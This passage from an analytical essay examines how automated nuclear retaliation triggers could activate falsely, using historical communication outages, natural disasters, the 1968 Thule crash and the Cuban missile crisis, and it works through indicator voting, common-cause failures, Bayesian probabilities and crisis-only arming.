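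A trigger with a 15-minute limit would not have fired during the 1961 outage, which lasted only four minutes. An outage caused by a fire at the relay station might have lasted for hours. Unlike a trigger, Power could also move the bombers without sending them to attack, and even after takeoff they would have turned back unless they received a further order.

A backup can also endanger the links it supports. Phillips notes that Thule was connected to American air defense headquarters by direct radio, a bomb alarm, and a radio relay aboard a B-52 circling nearby. A B-52 on this duty crashed in 1968. If its bombs had produced a nuclear explosion close to the base, both radio links would have gone dead and the alarm would have shown a detonation.

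### A solar storm that disrupted many kinds of radio

Routes can also fail together without sharing any equipment. The solar storm of May 1967 disrupted both American warning radars and the radio links to the bombers. Commanders at first took the radar interference for Soviet jamming. Knipp, Ramsay and colleagues explain in *The May 1967 great storm and radio disruption event* that SAC's main system for reaching its aircraft used high-frequency radio, which travels long distances by reflecting off the upper atmosphere. X-rays from a solar flare on May 23 made the atmosphere on the sunlit side of the Earth absorb these signals. The flare also emitted radio noise at frequencies from 0.01 to 9 gigahertz, and all three warning radar sites, in Alaska, Greenland and England, had the sun in view.

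The order of events made the situation look worse. Delores Knipp told CBS News that the second of three solar bursts degraded SAC's communications with its aircraft, and that the third then began to degrade the radars. Commanders' contact with their aircraft was already unreliable when their warning system appeared to come under attack.

Air Force solar forecasters needed about ten minutes to identify the cause, according to National Geographic. If the bombers had taken off, Knipp and colleagues argue, recalling them by radio would have been difficult and perhaps impossible. How close they came to taking off is less certain. EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* notes that no detailed record exists of what each base did. The 2016 reconstruction by Knipp and colleagues relies partly on their own memories, and some of them took part in the events.

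The disruption lasted much longer than the alarm. Charged particles from the sun reached the polar regions late on May 23 and intermittently shut down most high-frequency radio there, and outages continued for more than a week. No practical time limit would be long enough to outlast such a disturbance, although a heartbeat that got through in a clearer interval would have reset the timer. A route that does not use radio is better protection. Knipp and colleagues found no record of strong electric currents in the ground during the storm, so buried cables probably kept working, though a different storm might affect them too.

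### Fifty missiles in Wyoming

A line can be intact and powered and still carry no usable messages. On October 23, 2010, communication broke down at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming between 50 Minuteman III missiles and the five launch control centers that oversee them. The centers regularly send each missile a query about its condition. An Air Force spokesman told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the queries had somehow got out of step and blocked one another, as if 50 people were talking at once on the same walkie-talkie frequency.

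The crews took about 45 minutes to diagnose and isolate the problem. They then switched control of all 50 missiles to a single center, which normally controls ten. *US Investigates Nuclear Missile Incident* (Pessin, 2010) reported that investigators suspected a faulty circuit board, and that the same type of part had failed at two other missile control centers in the late 1990s. Copies of such a part can share a defect, so installing more of them gives less protection than it would if they failed independently.

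Accounts disagree on how complete the loss of communication was. Arms Control Wonk's *Out of Control* (2010) relayed press reports that the missiles had entered a "launch facility down" status, in which crews could no longer communicate with them. The Air Force spokesman denied an outright outage, and the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Pentagon* reported the service's assurance that it never lost the ability to launch. However, the official article, *No Significant Threat From Missile Communication Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010), said communication was suspended for nearly 45 minutes.

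The failure affected the link between the missiles and their crews, so nobody lost contact with the president. The incident is still relevant to time limits, because one faulty part disrupted a military network built for nuclear war for three times as long as a 15-minute limit would allow. The Air Force also sent troops to the silos, who found no damage or sign of sabotage, whereas an automatic trigger would have had no equivalent way to check.

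### The Iberian blackout

Civilian networks can stay down much longer. On April 28, 2025, the electricity grid of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed shortly after midday, and operators did not fully restore it until early the next morning. Many mobile phone masts switched to batteries, then shut down over the following hours as the batteries ran out.

Because of this delay, routes that survive the original failure can still go silent together later. If several relay stations have batteries of similar size, they will stop at about the same time, and the trigger will register a sudden loss of contact hours after the power failed. A nuclear command network should have enough generators and fuel to run much longer than a phone mast, so the blackout is weak evidence of how often such a network would fail. It does show that an outage of many hours can begin in two countries at once without an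 attack.

### Leaders killed by conventional weapons

In all of these cases the leaders were alive and contact with them would eventually have resumed. If a conventional strike kills the leaders, the loss of contact is real and permanent.

On June 13, 2025, Israeli strikes killed Iranian armed forces chief of staff Mohammad Bagheri, Revolutionary Guards commander Hossein Salami, and several other senior officers. Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei survived and quickly appointed replacements. Israel killed one of them, Ali Shadmani, a few days later. From June 18, the Iranian government itself cut most of the country's internet access for several days, citing Israeli cyberattacks. Khamenei reportedly took shelter and avoided electronic communications.

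Iran had no nuclear weapons and no known retaliation trigger, but the episode is a good test of how such a trigger would behave. A trigger that monitored the dead commanders' headquarters might have registered a loss of command while the Supreme Leader was alive and Iran was firing missiles at Israel. Its list of commanders would have gone out of date on the first day, and again when Shadmani died. If it had relied on public networks, the government's own shutdown would have cut them off. A trigger that monitored Khamenei directly might have registered his precautions as his death.

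The Israeli strike that killed Khamenei in 2026 went further because it removed the head of state. But Iran's constitution provides for a temporary council of the president, the head of the judiciary and a senior jurist to take over his duties. A trigger that relied only on signals from Khamenei's office would never have received another one, even though the country still had lawful leaders.

Neither attack involved a nuclear weapon, but an attack of this kind can satisfy a large part of a trigger condition.

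| Part of the trigger condition | Would a conventional strike on the leadership satisfy it? |
|---|---|
| The system is armed | Probably, if a crisis or war is already under way |
| Ground shock or air pressure | Possibly, at sensors close to the bombed command post |
| Light from a nuclear explosion | No, unless a sensor fails |
| Radiation | No, unless a sensor fails or the strikes also damage a nuclear site |
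| Silence for the full time limit | Yes, if the strike kills those on the monitored lines or destroys the lines |
| No lawful successor can command | Not necessarily, and the trigger cannot measure it |

If a conventional raid kills the leaders, neither a longer time limit nor better communication links protect against a false launch, because the leaders cannot resume contact. The only remaining barrier is the requirement for evidence that the explosions were nuclear, so a trigger with weak light and radiation sensors would be dangerously close to launching.

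Some governments may want their forces to retaliate for such a raid, as the wording of North Korea's announced provision suggests. A launch would then follow the government's policy, but it would still be a false activation of a trigger designed to respond to nuclear attack. The policy would also make the first use of nuclear weapons depend on an automatic judgment about whether the leaders were dead.

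### Whether redundant links make silence reliable

Defenders of automated retaliation can reply that a nuclear power does not depend on ordinary phone lines. Hays describes the American nuclear command system as among the most hardened infrastructures in national defense. Because such a system uses buried cables, satellites, aircraft and several kinds of radio, a total loss of contact should be very rare, and an estimate of ten a year would be far too high. Such a loss would therefore be strong evidence that something terrible had happened.

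The cases partly support this reply. In 2010 the crews had other command systems available throughout, according to the Air Force. In 1967 the forecasters' explanation reached senior decision makers despite the radio disruption, so some links were working. None of the American cases involved a total loss of contact with the national leadership. The 1961 failure is the strongest evidence against the reply, because SAC had duplicate lines and believed they could not all fail together.

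Extra routes protect well against small independent faults, which are mostly short, but less well against the failure of a shared relay station, a design error or a solar storm. Suppose they reduce losses of communication from ten a year to one in ten years, but the remaining losses all come from serious damage and last 210 minutes on average. Losses are then 100 times rarer overall, but those longer than an hour fall only from 0.40 a year to about 0.075, or one in 13 years.

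The remaining losses are also more likely in a crisis, when an enemy may sabotage cables, jam satellites or attack computer networks without using nuclear weapons. Hays warns that replacing old analog equipment with digital systems creates new vulnerabilities in cyberspace and the electromagnetic spectrum. Silence on a well-protected network would be good evidence that something serious had happened, but the cause could be either a nuclear attack on the leaders or a successful cyberattack on their communications.

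Designers cannot easily measure how rare total silence is. If it is expected once in a century, a decade without it proves little, so they have to calculate the rate from diagrams of the network. SAC's confidence in its duplicate circuits before November 1961 had a similar basis. Engineers can improve this estimate by tracing every cable on the ground and shutting down relay stations one at a time to see which routes fail together.

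## Combining the indicators

Every indicator in a trigger condition can be set off by something other than a nuclear attack. Defenders of automated retaliation can accept this and still argue that the trigger is safe, because a false signal has no effect unless several different indicators respond at the same time.

The best argument for requiring several indicators to agree is that they measure physically different things. An earthquake produces no double flash, lightning does not shake the ground, and a broken cable emits no radiation. If each indicator errs only occasionally and for unrelated reasons, they will almost never all err together. According to Barrett's RAND analysis of accidental nuclear war, *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, American and Russian early warning systems rely on the same idea when they check satellites against radars.

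### Any, all, or k of n

Under an "any" rule, a single indicator satisfies the trigger condition. An "all" rule requires every indicator, and a "k of n" rule requires at least $k$ of the $n$ indicators. If the indicators are independent and each is on with probability $p$, the chance that at least $k$ are on is

$$P(\text{at least } k \text{ of } n) = \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j} p^j (1-p)^{n-j}$$

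Suppose each of three explosion indicators detects 90% of attacks and is falsely on 1% of the time. With $p = 0.9$, the formula gives the share of attacks the rule detects, and with $p = 0.01$, it gives the share of time the rule is falsely satisfied.

| Rule | Attacks missed | Time falsely satisfied per year |
|---|---|---|
| One indicator alone | 10% | 88 hours |
| Any of three | 0.1% | 260 hours |
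| Two of three | 2.8% | 2.6 hours |
| All three | 27% | 32 seconds |

A two-of-three rule gives fewer false readings and misses fewer attacks than a single indicator, which is why engineers like voting. Requiring all three indicators to agree almost eliminates false readings but misses more than a quarter of the attacks.

A sensible rule requires silence from the leadership in every case and takes a vote only among the explosion indicators. If silence were one of three votes, ground shock and light could satisfy a two-of-three rule while the president was still in contact by telephone.

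Designers also have to decide how to count an indicator whose sensors have stopped working. Suppose this happens to one of the three indicators in the example. If the rule counts it as a "no", both of the others must be "yes", and the trigger misses 19% of attacks. If the rule counts it as a "yes", a "yes" from either of the others is enough, and the rule is falsely satisfied for about 174 hours a year.

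Many sensors can stop working at once. NORAD's history for 1966 records that the blackout of November 1965 left 13 Bomb Alarm sites temporarily unable to report a nuclear explosion. Investigators first blamed power failures at the sites, but the power had failed at the relay stations that carried their signals. (The history mentions no false detonation signals, so it does not support the story that two alarms turned red.)

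The same history describes 477L, the American detection system whose prototype was designed to combine seismic, optical and electromagnetic sensors. The prototype operated around Washington and Baltimore for about 20 months from July 1964. Tests showed that its data were unreliable, which was one reason the Pentagon gave up planning a national version. The history does not specify whether the prototype missed explosions, reported ones that had not happened or measured them badly, but using several kinds of sensor was not enough to make it reliable.

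Too much sensor redundancy may make both errors more likely, according to slides from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Is there a ghost in the machine* (2018), because it increases the chance of conflicting readings and complicates the equipment that processes them. The voting formula does not account for this, because it assumes that combining the votes adds no complexity and never goes wrong.

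### How often independent errors coincide

The table treats each indicator as on or off at a random moment. Working out how often a trigger would activate falsely also requires knowing how often each indicator comes on and how long it stays on.

Suppose each of three independent indicators comes on falsely $\lambda$ times a year and stays on for a time $\tau$. Any given indicator is then on for a fraction $\lambda\tau$ of the time, and two given indicators are on together for a fraction $(\lambda\tau)^2$. The third comes on $\lambda$ times a year, so it completes the set $\lambda(\lambda\tau)^2$ times a year. Since any of the three could be the last to come on, the total rate is

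$$R = 3\lambda^3\tau^2$$

If each of the three indicators independently gives one false reading a year, lasting an hour ($\tau = 1/8766$ of a year), all three coincide about once in 26 million years, which can make a trigger look safe.

The estimate is sensitive to its inputs, though. If each false reading lasts a day instead of an hour, the coincidence happens once in about 44,000 years. If a conventional war instead raises the rate of false readings from one to 100 a year, coincidences become a million times more frequent, at once in 26 years, even though the indicators are still independent.

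If each indicator again gives one false reading a year, but a common cause also sets off all three once in 1,000 years, that cause produces false agreement more than 25,000 times as often as chance does. The overall rate is therefore once in 1,000 years, and chance agreement has almost no effect on it. A fourth independent indicator would make chance agreement rarer than once in 100 billion years, but if the common cause also set off that indicator, the overall rate would remain once in 1,000 years.

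A common cause this rare would be very hard to notice because it would account for only one in a thousand of each indicator's false readings. Ten years of records would contain about 30 false readings, and there would be a 99% chance that the common cause had produced none of them, in which case the records would look just like those of three independent indicators.

An estimate of once in 1,000 years may even be optimistic. Reliability engineers often assume that 1% to 10% of the failures in duplicated equipment are shared. Indicators that work on different physical principles should share fewer failures than duplicates do, but if even 1% were shared, there would be a shared failure every century.

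Asteroids are one common cause whose frequency is roughly known. Barrett quotes a 1994 estimate that about eight a year explode in the atmosphere with at least a kiloton of energy. If they fall evenly over the Earth, one explodes within 100 km of any given capital about every 2,000 years. Most break up too high to shake the ground much, so an asteroid could set off some of the explosion indicators but might not set off all of them. It is also unlikely to cut a buried cable, so the silence would need another cause.

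### The crash near Thule

On January 21, 1968, a fire broke out in a B-52 bomber on airborne alert near the Thule warning radar in Greenland. The crew bailed out before they could contact Strategic Air Command. The empty aircraft flew over the base and crashed on the sea ice seven miles away, where the conventional explosives in its hydrogen bombs went off without causing a nuclear explosion. The United States ended its airborne alert the next day, according to *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*.

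Scott Sagan analyzed the crash in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), which Phillips draws on in an account published by the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation. Phillips points out that a nuclear explosion at the crash site would have cut both of NORAD's radio links to Thule, including the one relayed by the B-52, and turned the bomb alarm red.

Phillips adds two details that make this more worrying. Designers could not yet guarantee that the bombs would produce no nuclear yield if their conventional explosives detonated by accident. And the map of B-52 routes that the president had approved showed no flight near Thule, so officials in Washington would have had a reason to rule out an accident.

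The aircraft that carried one of the three channels also carried the bombs that could disable the other two. Agreement among the channels would still have seemed convincing, since they used different equipment. A diagram of the communications network would not have shown this link, because it depended on what else the aircraft carried.

Losing Thule would also have been suspicious in itself. Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues note in *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972* that an enemy could deceive, black out or attack the warning radars, but that commanders could treat such interference as a possible sign of attack. This is reasonable for human commanders, who can then look for other evidence. An automatic rule based on the same reasoning would count the loss of one radar site toward the decision to retaliate.

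It is unclear whether the bomb alarm was still working in January 1968. *Bomb Alarm Network*, an online history, gives its operating years as 1961 to 1967, but these dates may be approximate, since NORAD's records say the system became fully operational in September 1962. NORAD's history for 1966 suggests that the network was expected to keep running. Planners were choosing new sites that August, and in September NORAD accepted an offer of backup power for one of the three sensors at each site. The Air Force could still have closed the network in 1967. Only Wentworth's uncorroborated story of a damaged alarm cable implies that it was working in 1968.

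If the alarm had already failed, NORAD would have seen two dead links and no report of a detonation. A retaliation trigger that required both silence and a flash would not have been met, because only the silence would have been present. Even with a working alarm, a launch would have been unlikely because Washington would still have been in contact with its forces. A similar accident near the national command posts would be far more dangerous.

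### Japan in 2011 and Tonga in 2022

Natural disasters can set off several indicators without any nuclear weapon. On March 11, 2011, a magnitude 9 earthquake struck off northeastern Japan. The earthquake and tsunami cut power to millions of homes and damaged telephone networks. The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant lost its cooling, and three of its reactors melted down. Hydrogen explosions wrecked three reactor buildings between March 12 and March 15, and radiation spread over the region.

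A crude trigger would have registered ground shock across much of the country, a rise in air pressure close to the plant, radiation and failed communication lines. It would not have registered a double flash, because burning hydrogen is far too cool to produce one. The government in Tokyo also stayed in contact with the country throughout, so a trigger that monitored the national leadership should not have detected a loss of contact.

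The first hydrogen explosion came about 25 hours after the earthquake, so a rule that required the indicators to respond within the same hour would not have combined the two events. But designers have a reason to keep an indicator on for much longer. A nuclear attack may destroy a sensor seconds after it reports, and the trigger would lose that evidence if the indicator turned off when the sensor stopped transmitting. If the seismic indicator had stayed on until someone reset it, the trigger could have combined the earthquake with the radiation a day later.

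The timing of the Hunga Tonga–Hunga Ha'apai volcano's eruption on January 15, 2022 more closely resembled that of an attack. Estimates of the eruption's energy range from a few megatons to more than a hundred. The US Geological Survey gave it a magnitude of 5.8, the same as it lists for the largest bomb ever exploded, though the two figures may be on different scales. The pressure wave traveled around the world several times. That evening, debris flowing along the sea floor cut Tonga's only international cable and a second cable connecting the capital to the outer islands. The international cable took about five weeks to repair.

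A post on one of the outer islands would have registered ground shock, a pressure wave and loss of contact with the capital, all within hours. A rule that required only these three indicators could have mistaken the eruption for a decapitating nuclear attack. The eruption also produced nearly 200,000 lightning flashes, which could have set off a simple electromagnetic pulse sensor. But it produced no double flash or radiation, and the prime minister was alive.

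Distant pressure gauges would have been less of a problem. Thousands of kilometers away, the pressure changed by only about 0.1 to 0.2 kilopascals over several minutes. A damaging blast wave is at least ten times as strong and lasts seconds, so the two would be easy to tell apart with a gauge that records the whole pressure curve.

| Indicator | Thule, as it happened | Thule, had a bomb exploded with nuclear yield | Japan, 2011 | Tonga, 2022 |
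|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground shock | Weak at most | Yes | Yes, over a wide area | Yes |
| Air pressure | Weak at most | Yes | Only near the plant | Yes, near the volcano |
| Double flash | No | Yes | No | No |
| Radiation | Contamination at the crash site | Yes | Yes, from the next day | No |
| Loss of contact with the area | The B-52 relay only | Yes | In part | Yes |
| Loss of contact with national leaders | No | No | No | Only for the outer islands |

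The table supports part of the case for combining indicators. A trigger that required a double flash would have rejected both natural disasters and the 2019 accident at Nyonoksa. Adding pressure gauges to seismometers would have helped much less, because a large eruption sets off both.

Checking for a double flash does not rule out a false activation when a nuclear explosion is the common cause of the indicators, as it could have been at Thule. The same problem arises in Barrett's scenario of a mistaken launch through Perimeter, in which a terrorist bomb explodes near the capital. He also considers an attack by a third country such as China, which would probably strike communications at about the same time as other targets. A third party might also fake several indicators to provoke a launch.

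### Programs that fail together

Even if nothing in the outside world links the indicators, their signals all pass through the equipment that applies the rule, and a fault there can cause a false alarm. In June 1980, a single faulty chip at NORAD made displays at several command posts show incoming missiles. Barrett points out that requiring satellites and radars to agree does not prevent this kind of false alarm, because the fault arises outside both systems. Communications can also depend on a shared point, such as the relay station whose failure cut off Strategic Air Command in 1961.

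Designers can protect against a faulty chip by having several computers vote, but computers that run the same program share its mistakes. One remedy is N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs from the same specification. If one of three versions makes a mistake, the other two can outvote it, provided they do not make the same mistake.

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether independently written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two American universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program that processed simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile, a task similar to that of a retaliation trigger. Each version ran on a million test inputs.

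Most versions were quite reliable, and six never failed. But two or more versions failed on the same input 1,255 times, about ten times as often as expected if they failed independently. As many as eight versions failed on a single input. Knight and Leveson rejected the independence model at the 99% confidence level for the problem they studied, according to the engineer Jack Ganssle, who quotes their conclusion.

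The likely reason is that some inputs are harder than others. Programmers working separately can still overlook the same difficult case or make the same mistake in geometry. In a retaliation trigger, the difficult cases would include partial sensor damage, clocks that disagree and messages that arrive out of order, all of which are most common during an attack or a severe accident.

Based on the published failure counts, a two-of-three vote among these programs would still have failed about 19 times less often, on average, than a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed more than 600 times less often. A designer who assumed independence would therefore have underestimated the vote's failure rate by a factor of more than 30.

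The experiment was limited to student programmers and one fairly small problem, and supporters of N-version programming criticized it. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses some of these critics of misstating the work and stresses that the experiment examined only whether versions fail independently. That narrow result is enough here, because the case for a very low rate of false activation depends on independence. Butler and Finelli go further in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical systems require.

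Cost used to discourage designers from writing many versions. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with it again because language models have made programs much cheaper to produce. But versions written by one model, or by models trained on similar code, may well share more mistakes than versions written by 27 people. Every version would also follow the same specification. If the specification treats a rejected heartbeat as silence, all the versions will do the same and vote the same way.

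### The probability that an activation is genuine

Suppose the trigger has acted. The chance that a real attack caused it depends on how often real attacks happen as well as on how often the system errs. Let $r_A$ be the yearly rate of decapitating nuclear attacks, $d$ the share of them that the trigger detects, and $r_F$ the yearly rate of false activation. Bayes's rule then gives

$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{activation}) = \frac{r_A\,d}{r_A\,d + r_F}$$

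This example assumes an attack rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, a detection rate of 90%, and the common cause described earlier, which sets off the whole trigger once in 1,000 years. A million years of armed operation would contain 1,000 false activations and 100 real attacks, of which the trigger would detect 90. Of the 1,090 activations, 90, or about 8%, would be genuine.

If the designers had left out the common cause and used only the rate of chance coincidences, once in 26 million years, they would have calculated a 99.96% probability that an activation was genuine. The two calculations use the same sensors and attack rate, and differ only in whether a rare event can set off all the sensors at once.

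The share of activations that would be genuine depends heavily on the attack rate, which nobody knows. With an attack rate of 1 in 1,000 a year, 47% of activations would be genuine, and with 1 in 100,000, less than 1% would be. If the system were armed only in a crisis, the attack rate should be higher during the armed period. But a crisis also brings more explosions, more damaged cables and more bombers in the air, so the rate of false activation would rise too.

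### How the costs of the two errors set the threshold

How certain a trigger should be before launching depends on how bad each error is. Let $p$ be the probability that the attack is real, $C_F$ the cost of a false activation, and $C_M$ the cost of a missed attack. Launching has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_F$, and holding back has an expected cost of $p\,C_M$. Launching is the less costly choice only when $p\,C_M > (1-p)\,C_F$, or

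$$p > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}$$

Combining this with Bayes's rule gives the highest acceptable rate of false activation, $r_F = r_A\,d\,C_M/C_F$. The table uses the same illustrative attack and detection rates as before.

| Cost of a false activation compared with a missed attack | Required probability of a real attack | Highest acceptable rate of false activation |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth as bad | 9% | Once in 1,100 years |
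| Equally bad | 50% | Once in 11,000 years |
| 10 times as bad | 91% | Once in 110,000 years |
| 100 times as bad | 99% | Once in 1.1 million years |

The trigger in the example falsely activates once in 1,000 years, so it would narrowly fail even the most lenient of these standards.

People disagree about how much harm each error would do because they disagree about what retaliation achieves. A false activation would start a nuclear war that nobody had chosen, kill millions of people abroad and probably bring a counterattack on a country that was still intact. After a real attack, retaliation would not bring back the dead. One could therefore argue that missing an attack does almost no further harm, or even saves lives. The required probability would then be close to 100%, which no practical trigger could reach.

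Supporters of automated retaliation can reply that this judges the trigger at the wrong moment. Its purpose is to deter the attack, and a system known not to retaliate would deter nobody. On this view, one should compare a world with the trigger to a world without it. Supporters might add that retaliation could destroy weapons the enemy was saving for a second strike, although the enemy might already have fired most of its weapons.

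If a false activation is as bad as a decapitating attack, a trigger that falsely activates once in 1,000 years is worth having only if it deters more than one such attack in that time. If these attacks would happen only once in 10,000 years without the trigger, the trigger would cause about ten wars for every attack it could prevent. If they would happen once a century, it could be worthwhile. Historical records can't show which rate is closer to the truth, because deterred attacks leave no trace.

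A secret trigger cannot deter an enemy who doesn't know about it. Barrett suggests that the most important audience for Perimeter may have been Soviet generals, who would feel less need to strike first or launch on warning if they trusted the system to retaliate. He notes that some Western analysts consider such a system less dangerous than a launch-on-warning policy for this reason. Assessing its overall risk would then require weighing its false activations against the launches on false missile alarms that it prevented, and the rate of those launches is just as uncertain.

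## Switching the system on only in a crisis, with a crew as the last check

Korobushin's only answer to the question about earthquakes was that the Dead Hand would be off except during a crisis. Defenders of automated retaliation often propose the same safeguard, usually along with a human crew that has to act before anything launches. Both would prevent some false activations, but how many depends on how a crisis affects the sensors, the communication lines and the people.

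### How much crisis-only arming reduces the risk

Suppose, for illustration, that a trigger would activate falsely at a rate of 1 in 1,000 a year if it stayed on in peacetime. Call this rate $r_0$. If the trigger is on for only a fraction $f$ of the time, and a crisis multiplies its false rate by $m$, the yearly risk is

$$R = f\,m\,r_0$$

The table assumes that the trigger is on 1% of the time, or about two weeks every four years.

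| Effect of a crisis on the false rate | Yearly risk | Compared with a system always on in peacetime |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100,000 | 100 times lower |
| 10 times higher | 1 in 10,000 | 10 times lower |
| 100 times higher | 1 in 1,000 | The same |
| 300 times higher | 3 in 1,000 | Three times higher |

The benefit disappears when $m$ reaches $1/f$, so it depends on crises being short. If a state fought one five-year war every 50 years and kept its trigger armed throughout, the trigger would be on 10% of the time, and an $m$ of 10 would cancel the benefit.

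A trigger that relies on several indicators coinciding can easily reach a hundredfold increase. With three independent indicators, the rate of chance coincidences grows with the cube of each indicator's error rate. If each indicator errs 4.6 times as often in a crisis, false coincidences become about 100 times as frequent, and at 6.7 times they become about 300 times as frequent. For a trigger whose main weakness is a common cause, $m$ is how much more often that cause occurs in a crisis.

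Crisis-only arming also leaves the country without the trigger in a surprise attack. This drawback is probably small, since *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* describes the probability of an unprovoked nuclear strike as minimal even at the worst moments of the Cold War. But if one real attack in ten would come without a crisis, and crises made false activation 100 times more likely, the state would lose a tenth of its protection without reducing the risk of false activation.

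### The false warnings of October 1962

The Cuban missile crisis is the best-documented case of a crisis producing false warnings. American warning radars all faced north and could not detect a missile launched from Cuba, so the Air Force hurriedly turned three other radars toward the island. *Operation Falling Leaves* (Kelly, 2012) quotes at length from Sagan's account of this effort in *The Limits of Safety*. At Laredo, Texas, the control center was staffed by inadequately trained contractors who had no quick way to test the radar. The radar at Thomasville, Alabama, was out of service for more than 16% of the emergency. Sagan found at least three false warnings in the log books. The official after-action reports mentioned no serious false warnings and recommended setting up the same system in the next crisis.

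On October 26, the radar at Moorestown, New Jersey, the only one of the three then working, detected a Titan II missile on a test flight from Florida. The operators had not been told about the test. They expected at most five minutes' warning of a missile from Cuba, and they took a few minutes to see that this one was heading away from the country. The Pentagon had already postponed a test flight over Cuba because it might alarm Soviet forces there, but apparently nobody had considered that a test might also alarm the operators of the new American radars.

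Two days later, shortly before 9 a.m., Moorestown reported that a missile from Cuba would land near Tampa at 9:02. NORAD realized the alarm was false when nothing exploded. The operators had been running a test tape that simulated such a launch when a satellite came over the horizon where a real missile would have appeared. According to David Wright's *Six Close Calls During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2015), two safety checks should have prevented the confusion, but the office that normally told the operators about passing satellites was busy with other work because of the crisis, and the radars that could have contradicted Moorestown were not operating.

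That afternoon the Laredo radar, which had just begun operating, mistook a satellite for two missiles over Georgia. According to Phillips's list of mishaps, published by the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, NORAD thought the report came from Moorestown and was therefore more reliable, and Moorestown did not correct the error.

None of the three warnings was of a nuclear explosion, so none would have set off a retaliation trigger that required one. They are better evidence of why errors multiply in a crisis: untested equipment, half-trained crews, distracted offices and backups that are not ready. A retaliation system could easily have the same problems. According to the 2001 chapter, putting Soviet forces on high alert could involve activating reserve command centers and communication channels and deploying mobile relay stations, and so relying on equipment that is idle most of the time.

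A crisis can also make harmless explanations harder to believe. Around midnight on October 25, a guard at an air defense center in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm at every base in the area. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wiring mistake triggered the signal for nuclear-armed interceptors to take off instead. The pilots knew there would be no practice drills at DEFCON 3, the readiness level then in force, so they believed war had begun. Someone drove a car from the command center to stop the aircraft as they started down the runway.

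Phillips's list gives a very crude estimate of the multiplier. About ten of his mishaps happened during the two weeks of the crisis and about ten in the other 38 years he covers, so the crisis rate was roughly 1,000 times higher. This is certainly an overestimate, because historians have searched the records of October 1962 much more thoroughly than those of ordinary weeks, and several of the mishaps were provocative flights or alerts rather than false warnings. But if Phillips left out nine peacetime mishaps for every one he included, the crisis rate would still be about 100 times higher, which is enough to cancel the benefit in the example.

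### Strikes on warning radars and bomber bases

In 1962 the superpowers did not attack each other's nuclear forces, but Ukraine has since attacked parts of Russia's in a conventional war. In May 2024, Ukrainian drones damaged an early-warning radar at Armavir in southern Russia, and within days another drone targeted a radar of the same network near Orsk, far to the east. On June 1, 2025, Ukraine launched drones from trucks parked near several Russian air bases, including Olenya in the Arctic and Belaya in Siberia, thousands of kilometers apart. The drones destroyed or damaged bombers of types that can carry nuclear weapons.

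The drones carried small explosive charges, which a competent detector should not register as nuclear, but they could still affect a retaliation trigger indirectly. A damaged radar can no longer show that the sky is empty, which removes a check against false alarms for both the trigger and the people around it. Near-simultaneous explosions at bases far apart could also wrongly satisfy a rule that treats wide separation as a sign of a large attack, if the rule is crude enough to count small explosions.

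The bomber strikes also show how raising the alert level can create a new kind of event that could be mistaken for a nuclear attack. Russian bombers do not normally carry nuclear weapons, but the 2001 chapter lists loading them as a possible step after an order for high alert. If a drone hit a loaded bomber, the fire could set off the conventional explosives in its weapons, as the crash near Thule did in 1968. Sensors at the base might then detect an explosion and radiation while the base's communications failed, and the lack of a double flash would be the main sign that this was not a nuclear attack.

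Such strikes may also persuade leaders to switch the system on. According to the chapter, Russia's doctrine of the 1990s allowed it to consider a nuclear first strike after an attack on key parts of its warning or command systems. Podvig observes that the 2024 doctrine does not explicitly require an attack to be nuclear for Russia to respond with nuclear weapons.

But Russia did not respond to these strikes with nuclear weapons. Podvig sees some evidence that the danger of escalation has made all sides more cautious in judging events, even though the war has brought together almost every factor that makes accidents more likely. Designers would have to build such caution into a trigger. A state that kept one armed throughout the war would also have had it on for more than four years, so it could no longer claim that the system was nearly always off.

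### Who can turn the trigger on, and how it turns off

In the Soviet arrangement that the chapter describes, only the supreme commander could authorize a retaliatory launch in advance. An order for high alert would probably have required him too, although the General Staff could take some of the steps by itself. If only one person can arm the system, it stays off more of the time, but an attacker can keep it off by killing him before he arms it. Letting several commanders arm it solves this problem but makes unwanted arming more likely.

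In October 1962, commanders raised alert levels that their governments wanted to keep low. General Lauris Norstad, the NATO commander, agreed with the British prime minister not to put NATO on alert, to avoid provoking the Soviet Union. Several of his subordinates nonetheless put bases in West Germany, Italy, Turkey and Britain on alert. The head of Britain's Bomber Command made his nuclear forces ready to launch within 15 minutes, without authorization from the prime minister or the defense minister. If officers at that level can arm a retaliation trigger, the assumption that it will be on 1% of the time may be far too low.

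Arming the system can make a crisis worse. The chapter warns that an adversary can read a move to high alert as a willingness to use nuclear weapons. Belyakov's 1985 proposal to notify the adversary when the system was activated would have made this signal deliberate. A state could arm the system in secret to avoid alarming its enemy, but then the trigger could not deter an attack during the crisis.

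Switching a system on in a crisis also creates opportunities for mistakes. At Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, crews rushed the first Minuteman missiles into service during the Cuban crisis without the usual safety checks. No armed guards were available to transport the launch-enabling equipment and codes from separate storage, so the crews put everything in the silo with the missile. According to Phillips, one person could then have launched the missile. Crews repeatedly put missiles on alert and took them off again as they found and corrected errors.

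Turning the trigger off may be harder than turning it on. Suppose the crisis has ended and the leaders are alive, but a damaged relay station blocks both their order to disarm and their heartbeat messages. The system then stays armed while its silence timer runs out, which satisfies the silence condition. A similar danger was an argument against the stop-order version of Perimeter.

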